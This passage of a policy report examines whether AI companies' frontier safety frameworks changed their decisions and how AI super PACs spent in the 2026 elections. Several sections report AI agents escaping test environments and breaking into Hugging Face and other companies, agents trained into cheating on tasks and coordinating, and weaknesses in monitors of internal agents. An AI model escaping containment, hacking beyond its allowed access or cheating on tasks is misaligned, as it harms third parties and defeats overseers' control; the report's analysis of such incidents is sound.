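| If protections are missing | No general duty to pause | No release at High; halt development at Critical until protections are specified | No release until the company accepts the case for safety |
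| Effect of rivals' conduct | Adds a duty to delay if Anthropic leads or all close rivals are careful | May lower requirements after a rival's unsafe release, but not to the rival's level | Some protections may depend on whether others adopt them |

The policies differ even in which dangers they set thresholds for. OpenAI gave its first Critical rating for cyberattacks, a danger for which Anthropic's policy has no threshold.

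### Who copied whom

If the race-to-the-top claim is right, good practice at one company should spread to its rivals. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first RSP. OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind eight. By early 2026, Williams and Freund counted 11 companies that had followed Anthropic.

Eight of the 11 are American: OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and the coding start-up Magic. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had not published a policy by the end of 2025.

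Governments were also asking for commitments. In July 2023, two months before the first RSP, seven companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google promised the White House to test models before release, share information about risks and protect their models from theft. These promises included no capability thresholds and no commitment to pause, so they do not explain the if-then design. That autumn, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November, which gave OpenAI a reason to write one besides Anthropic's example.

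The commitments companies made in Seoul in May 2024 explain the later adoptions better than imitation or competition for staff does. Sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk before the next summit, in February 2025. Google DeepMind published its first framework four days before the Seoul commitments. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, which had all signed, published theirs in the first half of February 2025, though xAI's was only a draft. If imitation or competition for staff had been the main cause, the dates would probably not have been so close to the deadline.

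Anthropic may still have influenced those companies indirectly, because the Seoul commitments used the if-then design that Anthropic had adopted first. The companies published when they did because of the deadline, but the earlier policies help explain what they wrote. Some of the similarity also comes from METR, then called ARC Evals, which advised Anthropic on the first RSP and promoted the idea to others.

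Amodei also expects rivals to adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and the company says that some have built filters similar to its own against biological weapons. The policy texts are not enough to test this part of the claim, because a rival could copy such a filter without changing its policy.

Later revisions moved in different directions, but they made the policies more demanding in some areas. Companies now cover more kinds of misbehaviour by AI itself and pay more attention to models used internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

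The companies have weakened their promises to act alone. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened its exception for rivals, in February 2025 Google DeepMind made some protections depend on what other companies do, and that April OpenAI added its competitor clause. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone the following February. Dropping it fits poorly with the promise Anthropic and the others made in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The companies may have copied one another's exceptions or reached them separately because they faced the same competition, but in either case the race to the top did not preserve the most demanding promise, which was to pause alone.

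Williams and Freund hoped that other companies would copy Anthropic's risk reports, but feared that they would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own policies. OpenAI's rewrite is the first major test of how other companies would respond, but OpenAI attributed its stronger safeguards to Astra's abilities and the Hugging Face breach rather than to anything Anthropic had done. It will be even harder to attribute future safety frameworks to imitation, because California and New York now require large developers to publish them.

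## Whether the policies changed what companies did

The best evidence that a safety policy matters would be a case where a company followed one of its rules, lost money or time as a result, and had no other strong reason to act that way. A few decisions from 2025 and 2026 come close.

### Filters against biological weapons

Anthropic first used its ASL-3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help an amateur make a biological or chemical weapon, so it applied the protections without having established that the model could.

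The filters use computing power because they check conversations as they happen, and they sometimes block legitimate biologists. An early version, which Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the computing power needed to run a model by about 24% and the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic later made the filters cheaper, and Amodei wrote in January 2026 that they accounted for nearly 5% of the cost of running some models.

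This is the best case for the policy's influence, because Anthropic wrote the rule 20 months before it had a model the rule applied to. But Amodei has also given reasons unrelated to the rule. In a reply to critics reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says the safeguards are strong because trials produced worrying results and because Anthropic has blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for weapons. Given those concerns, he might have installed filters without any policy, though perhaps later or in a weaker form.

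OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, applying its protections for High biological risk to ChatGPT Agent, also without proof that the model had crossed the threshold. Two companies acting on similar rules is some evidence that the rules mattered, but both also faced the same danger and potential scandal, which might have led them to act anyway.

Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that its filters had not run on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are easier to identify than anonymous customers, so the danger was probably smaller than one would expect from the number of chats. Still, the protections did not cover these chats for their first eleven months.

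Until late 2025, Anthropic's thresholds had produced few other visible results. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) acknowledged in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the policy's requirements had so far applied mainly to misuse by people. Their report covered the danger from the models themselves, and they wrote it as practice for requirements that might apply later.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

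In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not make it generally available, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

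Anthropic's safety policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so it did not require the company to restrict the model, but Anthropic did so anyway. The policy may have contributed indirectly by giving the company staff and procedures for finding dangerous abilities before a launch.

Anthropic withheld its most capable model from general sale for about two months. Its third-quarter revenue and growth rate imply second-quarter sales of roughly $11.7 billion, or $3.9 billion a month. If general access would have raised sales by 10%, Anthropic lost about $780 million in revenue over the two months.

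The true cost of the restriction was much lower if Anthropic lacked the chips to serve the model to everyone. By the third quarter, the company was so short of computing power that it spent $5 billion on short-term contracts. The restriction also helped Anthropic commercially, because it made the model's answers harder for rivals to copy, gave large organisations a reason to work closely with the company, and brought publicity for a model supposedly too dangerous to sell.

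The danger was real, although its size is disputed. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and found a jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but found the practical gain in discovering flaws harder to establish. The design of Fable 5 also fits the safety explanation, because a company that was only short of chips would have had reason to ration all heavy use of the model. A chip shortage could still have influenced the date.

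Mowshowitz thinks that other legitimate considerations left Anthropic little choice in several of Amodei's examples of costly safety decisions, though he does not regard any of them as a scheme. That seems a fair reading of the Mythos decision too. Anthropic's capacity plans from April would show how much it sacrificed. If the company had enough chips to sell the model widely but used them for less profitable work, the safety decision cost it a lot of money.

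Anthropic's August report also disclosed an internal system called Model 2, which the company has no plans to release. This is weaker evidence of restraint, because Model 2 was only slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 nine days after the period the report covered. A company might decide not to release such a model simply because a better product was nearly ready.

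### OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability. On 18 August, OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). The newsletter also reported that OpenAI had delayed a release, citing a safety review.

OpenAI also faced early evidence that Astra might reach its Critical threshold for cyberattacks, which would require it to halt development until it had specified protections. It announced only a slowdown and a pause in some of its work. OpenAI could argue that it had only early evidence in August, and that the protections were ready when it confirmed the rating on 1 September. It began opening access to the model two days later.

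The new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%, which is a substantial cost. The cost of the delay is harder to estimate because OpenAI has not published its original planned launch date.

The framework was one of several pressures on OpenAI that August. Members of Congress had already demanded urgent action by the time OpenAI announced its slowdown (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company by 27 August (Linford, 2026, *Outside Auditors Open Up OpenAI's Agent Escape*). California sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The lawsuit came too late to explain the August changes, although OpenAI's lawyers may well have expected one.

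Anthropic's agents had also escaped from supposedly secure test environments and hacked into companies. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that after such incidents both companies reported slowing reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Both did so even though only OpenAI had a threshold for cyberattacks, so the incidents and the attention they attracted probably explain the slowdown better than OpenAI's framework does.

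The framework better explains why OpenAI publicly rated its own model Critical. The rating invited scrutiny from officials at a bad time for the company. It may also have appealed to some customers as a sign of the model's capability, but a company free to choose its own words would probably have described the danger more mildly.

OpenAI's changes addressed real faults. Its joint investigation with METR found that training had taught the agents to cheat on tasks and to coordinate with each other, as Linford reported. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors its internal agents, and found vulnerabilities in it as it existed up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About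 Twice as Fast* (2026).

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times, with increasing access. In May, METR (2026) published its review of the February report's section on automated research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was low, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response. Outside review therefore improved the company's account of the risk, but this is a smaller achievement than changing a decision about a model.

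The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered the risk that Anthropic's models might pursue their own goals in high-stakes settings. It relied only on the company's internal version of the August report, in which Anthropic had raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low".

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed "low", but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If METR is right, the main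 protection in July was the models' limited capability, which would disappear as models became more capable.

Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR said it had not changed its conclusions during Anthropic's checks. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an external review of the August report, according to Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*.

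Anthropic allowed METR a much closer look for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work from 12 August to 29 October. It interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's team still lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models.

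METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On a combined index of benchmark scores, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

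Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protect information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable motive, since publishing a method for faster AI research could intensify the race, but it means that competition limits what the public can learn about safety.

Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check would have given unusually direct evidence of how the company balances safety against speed, because its chips are scarce and those it uses for safety research cannot also be used to improve the next product.

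METR has a weaker form of the conflict of interest that Duflo and colleagues found among Gujarat's auditors. Anthropic does not pay METR, but METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had also received a job offer from Anthropic but declined it, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed their work.

### The threshold for automated research

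In November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, following a disagreement over a small difference in numbers. The public version of its August report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under 2 and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher than 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

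On 5 November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic made its declaration, which it based on expected progress.

METR's central figures may explain why the company relied on expectations. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then progress without AI would be about 1.18 times as fast as before. The actual pace is 1.6 times that, below the policy's threshold of 2. At the top of METR's interval, 2.8, the same calculation gives about 2.1, so the evidence could not rule out that the threshold had been crossed. Lorica notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

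Anthropic's policy calls for several protections once the threshold is met, including ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development and systematic tests of the models' behaviour. Anthropic had already started much of this work. It launched the security projects by April and met its goal for testing its own filters in October.

The firmest new duty is to get outside review of some risk reports. If a report covers models above the threshold and its redactions leave readers unable to judge the risk, at least one external reviewer must now examine a nearly complete version and publish its findings. The reviewer must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise criticise the company freely. Such criticism could embarrass the company, but review is a much smaller burden than delaying a model. Anthropic had also begun to give METR employee-like access before the declaration,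 according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models 20 days after the declaration. The declaration may have contributed to the pause, but the policy did not require one.

Anthropic had other reasons to make the declaration. METR had just published its doubts, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Investors can sue a company that leaves an important fact out of a share filing. The policy's main contribution was a definite written standard, "double the rate of progress", which let an outsider like METR check Anthropic's figures and challenge its conclusion.

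### Late documents and loose wording

Publishing safety information is one of the easiest promises for a company to keep, so failures to do so are revealing. The voluntary commitments companies made to the White House from 2023 included publishing reports on significant new models. In 2025, the press, mainly TechCrunch, described several gaps in what companies had published.

| Model | Document | Company's answer |
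|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Safety information appeared about three weeks after the public could use the model | The first release was experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1, April 2025 | No system card, OpenAI's usual safety report | The model was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4, July 2025 | A model card appeared about six weeks after launch | An adviser said the company had tested for dangerous abilities |

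Google and OpenAI both based their answers on how they classified the model. Those answers may have been correct under the companies' own definitions, but a promise about "significant" or "frontier" models is weak if the company decides which models qualify. For six weeks, outsiders had only the adviser's word that the Grok 4 tests had happened.

Companies and their critics can also disagree about which safeguards a policy requires. In February 2026, a watchdog group called The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without protections that its safety framework required. OpenAI had rated the model's cyberattack capability High. Fortune reported that OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the protections applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. The two sides disagreed about what the rule meant, so better testing would not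 have resolved the dispute.

Anthropic has reported some of its own failures. In a 2024 review of its first year under the policy, it admitted that it had completed one round of tests three days late and had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these failures posed minimal risk. In the August 2026 report, it disclosed more serious problems, including a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources, as Mowshowitz noted.

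### What the scorecards measure

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index. A panel of independent experts grades companies using public information and the companies' survey answers. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI far more capable than people.

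The index suggests that companies with the most developed safety policies also have generally better safety practices. The policies may not be the cause, since cautious companies also tend to write stricter ones. The panel also gives credit for publishing policies, so a company can raise its grade without changing how it develops its models.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies by checking their public disclosures against a detailed list based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. On protecting models from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

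A zero means that the researchers found no qualifying public evidence. A company may protect its models well but say little about it, partly because details could help thieves. The study is therefore better evidence of how open companies are than of how secure their models are. Still, a public promise does little to reassure people who cannot tell whether the company has kept it.

### How often a policy has cost a company something

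Anthropic's biological-weapons filters are the only clear case of a company paying for a protection that an existing rule required. OpenAI's similar protections for ChatGPT Agent may be a second, although less is known about their cost. The response to Astra's Critical rating was expensive, but the Hugging Face break-in would probably have forced much of it anyway. No threshold required the Mythos restriction, which may have cost Anthropic more than any of these measures.

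Amodei's own examples also suggest that the company's leaders sometimes accept commercial losses for reasons other than its safety policy, including their own convictions. As Mowshowitz summarises them, the examples include biological filters, safety reports, support for a California safety law, the dispute with the Department of War, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. Only the filters and the reports carry out requirements of the safety policy.

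Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had listed decisions that favoured speed, such as the large contracts for computing power and the heavy use of chips to accelerate AI research. Calvin also objected that Anthropic had created a separate compliance framework with no binding rules on its internal use of models. Amodei called the computing decisions ordinary business and said the framework and the loosened safety policy were needed for flexibility. But a company with that flexibility will seldom have to keep a promise it would rather drop.

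The number of costly decisions could be higher or lower than the public record suggests, because companies choose what to disclose. Suppose safety staff recommended delaying five models, and executives accepted two of the recommendations and rejected three. If the company announced only the two delays, outsiders wouldn't know that executives had ever overruled the safety staff. A company might also keep a costly delay secret so that it doesn't reveal its next model to rivals or alarm investors.

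Outside reviewers reduce this problem only if they can publish what they find. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the break-in, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to verify, and that reviewers should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. To show whether its policy changes decisions, a company could start by listing every launch that its safety staff asked to postpone, what the executives decided, and how long any delay lasted. Publishing the list a year late would give rivals little they could use.

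## Campaign money and the 2026 elections

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). A second tracker, run by the publication Transformer, put the total at $72.3 million, according to *AI and Crypto's Election Spending Spree Backfired Spectacularly* (Gil, 2026). On an average day, OpenAI takes in more than either sum. The spending could therefore be a good investment for the industry even if it only slightly raised the chance of a favourable law.

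### The two networks

Most of the money came from two networks with opposing aims. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and wants light regulation, with one national set of AI rules that overrides state laws. Public First started a few months later to oppose it.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A national framework in place of state AI laws | Stronger safeguards, and no freeze on state laws without adequate federal ones |
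| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen, $25 million; Ben Horowitz, $25 million; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million together | Anthropic, at least $20 million, to the non-profit only |
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Affiliated non-profit | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Spent for or against federal candidates | $37.6 million by early December | $20.8 million by July |

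The spending figures come from White's tracker, in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Networks*. By 1 December, Public First's Democratic arm alone had spent $18.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026).

Leading the Future has raised far more than it has spent on candidates. Its named donors gave about $76 million. Citation Needed lists $80.8 million, but that total seems to count a $5 million transfer between two of the network's committees twice. The network had just over $20 million left at the end of the elections. Some of the rest went to its non-profit and to a committee supporting a candidate for governor of Florida.

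The network said that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but the super PAC's filing for the year showed $50.3 million, as the news site NOTUS reported. The difference may include pledges not yet paid and money raised by the non-profit, which does not have to disclose its donors. Andreessen and Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave another $12.5 million in February 2026.

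Individuals gave nearly all of the money Leading the Future has disclosed. The donors include OpenAI's president, Brockman, and his wife, but not OpenAI itself, although news reports often call the group OpenAI's network. The AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000.

Anthropic itself gave much more than its executives did. It donated $20 million to Public First Action in February 2026 and donated again in July. Anthropic says neither donation can be used to influence an election. Amodei personally gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave it more than $2 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

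Anthropic's donations may still help the super PACs indirectly. If the donations pay for the non-profit's public education work, the non-profit can send more of its other donors' money to the super PACs. It is uncertain how much of the network depends on Anthropic. Public First Action's organisers said it had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios's *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given a quarter of that, and the non-profit does not have to name the donors who gave the rest.

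Meta funds super PACs focused on AI policy in Texas and California, and it and Google support another for California's legislative elections, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). Totals for congressional races exclude this spending. States have passed AI laws while Congress has stalled, so a state legislative seat may matter more to a developer than a House seat.

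xAI's Elon Musk personally gave more than $470 million to political groups, about six times what all the AI super PACs spent. But much of it went to general Republican causes, and Musk also owns businesses outside AI, so his donations are poor evidence of what an AI developer wants from Congress.

### How the money reaches an advertisement

Suppose an investor gives $12.5 million to Leading the Future. The super PAC reports the donation and passes some of it to Think Big, which reports the transfer. Think Big then pays Lantern Production Consultants, a Delaware company, for services that include making advertisements and buying airtime. The public can follow the money from the investor to Lantern but cannot see whom Lantern hired.

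Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). In May 2026, the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the Federal Election Commission that the arrangement broke disclosure rules. Leading the Future has said its tactics are legal. The commission did not have enough members to act on the complaint.

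Donors can hide their names by giving to a non-profit first. By the end of September, Jobs and Democracy had raised $20.7 million, including about $15.4 million from the non-profit Public First Action. Voters cannot tell from the filings whose money this was, because the non-profit is listed as the donor. Transformer criticised this practice in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. The criticism is fair, because transparency about AI companies is one of Public First Action's stated goals.

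Non-profits can also pay for advertisements themselves. If an advertisement criticises a senator's record on AI but avoids phrases such as "vote against", the group can often avoid reporting who paid for it. Petry (2026), in *Money in Politics Roundup*, describes two other gaps in the rules: payments to social media influencers are largely invisible, and a committee that receives its money shortly before an election may not have to name its donors until after the vote.

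Most viewers would not guess that an AI group had paid for these advertisements. Koltai (2026) found in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* that Leading the Future's network promoted a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA" and a Texas Republican it called a "MAGA warrior". Public First ran an advertisement in North Carolina against federal immigration enforcement and another in Texas that told officials to "seal the border", according to News From The States. A win by a candidate who had this kind of help therefore does not show that voters agree with the donors about AI.

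### The race for New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who co-wrote a state AI safety law, entered the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress in October 2025. Leading the Future made him its main target. The two networks spent $21.3 million on him, about $8.2 million opposing him and about $13 million supporting him, according to Sledge (2026) in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. In June 2026, he finished second to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, who won 39% of the vote.

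Leading the Future opposed Bores and Bores lost, but the two networks together spent more to help him than to defeat him. Observers also expected Lasher to win, and Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor, contributed $10 million to support him, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. Bloomberg's contribution and Leading the Future's spending total about $18 million. Rogelberg counted $19 million from pro-safety groups for Bores, which seems to include groups outside the Public First network. The outside money on each side was therefore roughly equal, and either side's spending could have had a large effect that the other's cancelled out.

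The attacks may have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, quoted in Axios's *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, says Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Calvin thinks the backlash took Bores to within a few thousand votes of winning. But Calvin supports the kind of regulation Bores wants, and Bores might have risen in the polls anyway as voters in a crowded race learned who he was.

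Leading the Future did not gain an ally in Congress either. Lasher had co-sponsored the same AI safety law and supports a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech, he told both AI companies that he would not take direction from them. The campaign therefore failed if its aim was to keep a supporter of AI regulation out of the seat. It may have succeeded in punishing the law's best-known author, although he might have lost without it.

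### Spending before November

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, 42% of it on the Bores race. In March, AI and cryptocurrency groups spent nearly $20 million on Democratic primaries in Illinois and mostly lost, as Brown (2026) reported in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*.

The Intercept found in late October that only about 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and Public First had spent $1.1 million. Observers told the publication that the networks had underestimated public anger about data centres and job losses and were now trying to avoid attention.

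Another possible explanation for the low share is that money has more influence in primaries. In a district that one party dominates, the primary usually decides who goes to Congress. Campaigns probably also change more votes in primaries, as Kalla and Broockman's experiments suggested. A network that wanted the most influence per dollar would therefore spend heavily on primaries even if the public liked AI. Fear of a backlash, however, better explains why Leading the Future still had tens of millions of dollars unspent in October.

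### The November results

Leading the Future's general-election spending eventually reached about $10 million. The largest share went to supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Including her primary runoff, the network spent $5.2 million on her behalf. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline", according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

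The table shows some of the competitive races in which AI groups had spent money. Most of the figures come from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Guardrails Alliance is a separate super PAC that wants stricter regulation, and Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group that promotes AI.

| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $5.2 million for Graham (R) | Graham lost |
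| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost in November |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
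| Colorado, 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Ricketts won |

The candidates' party explains the results in the table better than their views on AI do. Every losing candidate in the table is a Republican. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and most Republicans whom either AI network had supported in close races lost. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, but the candidate it supported in Alabama also lost.

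AI money was also a small part of what Republicans spent. The Senate Leadership Fund, a general Republican super PAC, spent $13 million trying to defeat Andrews, more than twice what Leading the Future spent on Graham. The results show that the AI donors could not reliably choose who won, although the losing candidates might have lost by more without their money.

### Why win rates mislead

By the end of June, Public First Action had supported candidates in 11 races, and all but Bores had won, according to a CNBC article on Rep. Ted Lieu's office website. This record is weak evidence of the group's influence unless we know how many of those candidates would have won anyway.

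The best data on this come from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, which Leading the Future used as its model. Fairshake advertised a win rate of about 92% in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

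A super PAC can deliberately produce a high win rate by backing candidates who are certain to win. If it spends $50,000 on each of 90 safe incumbents and $5 million on each of ten close races, and loses all ten, its win rate is 90%, even though it spent over nine-tenths of its money on candidates who lost. In 2026, AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together spent in 105 safe contests and 44 competitive ones, but nearly three-quarters of the money went to the competitive ones.

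A legislator in a safe race may still be grateful for the money or hope for more support next time, and may give donors the better access that Kalla and Broockman observed. To find out whether donations to safe incumbents benefit donors, researchers would have to track those incumbents' votes, bills and meetings after the election.

### Whether the threat works

A super PAC that loses elections could still influence legislators it never targets. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future warns them that it will attack anyone who pushes for AI regulation without the industry's input, and Public First promises to defend those who do. If deterrence works, the $8.2 million spent against Bores may have influenced dozens of members of Congress.

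The main precedent for the AI industry's campaign spending is the cryptocurrency industry's. In 2024, the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake network spent about $40 million on the Ohio Senate race, in which Sherrod Brown, a critic of the industry, lost his seat. Congress later passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency. But the 2024 elections also gave Republicans control of the Senate, which would probably have helped the industry even if legislators hadn't feared Fairshake. In 2026, Brown ran again and won despite $64 million in spending by the cryptocurrency industry. White thinks legislators now have less reason to fear Fairshake.

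There is some direct evidence that AI money discourages politicians from speaking out. Wilkins, in *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists*, quotes a prediction that in many cases "it is going to be easier to say nothing". Congress's limited progress on AI legislation before the elections is only weak evidence that politicians fear this money, because Congress made little progress on most other subjects too.

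Several politicians were not deterred from supporting AI regulation. Lasher kept his support while Leading the Future was attacking Bores for the same position. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill. He then criticised AI super PACs in his state Senate campaign and won his race in June.

These cases probably make deterrence look weaker than it is, because legislators who defy a super PAC have more reason to tell reporters than those who quietly decide not to sponsor a bill. A better test would compare how many AI bills legislators sponsored before and after Leading the Future launched in August 2025, separating those who face a serious primary challenge from those who do not. If only the challenged legislators began to sponsor fewer, deterrence would be a likely explanation. The public evidence so far is mainly interviews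 and individual cases like these, which are not enough to estimate the effect.

The threat could also backfire. In a poll cited by The Intercept, about three-quarters of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said they would be less likely to support a candidate who had help from an AI super PAC. Guardrails Alliance, which had an interest in the result, paid for the poll, and people's answers may not predict their votes. Still, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Opponents of the industry can now use its donations against the candidates who receive them, as Bores did.

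### Voters and data centres

Public opposition to AI was clearest in local votes on data centres. On 3 November, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. The measures, which CNBC counted in ten states, would restrict construction. Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. A Gallup poll cited in Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that 70% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area.

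These votes reflect opinions on data centres more than on AI safety. Opponents mention electricity bills, water use and air pollution, and someone can vote against a data centre without having an opinion on how long OpenAI should test its models. AI also seems to matter less to voters than its unpopularity suggests. An NBC News poll in March found that 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, but Blue Rose Research found that AI ranked 29th in importance among 39 issues. Kovacevich concluded that AI was not a top priority for voters.

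A donor can have more influence on questions that voters do not follow closely. Far fewer people will notice if Congress changes the definition of a model that needs testing than if a data centre is built near their homes. The industry's money may therefore have more effect on technical rules than on decisions about data centres.

Local opposition to data centres could slow frontier development without any change to AI law. Developers need data centres to train and run their models, so a town that refuses one affects them even if its voters do not care about AI safety. One refusal does little harm if the company can build elsewhere, but restrictions in many places would raise costs and cause delays. Leading the Future seems to have recognised this risk. In October, it began running advertisements through a new super PAC, Building the Future, which supports candidates who favour data centres.

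### What the companies spend on lobbying

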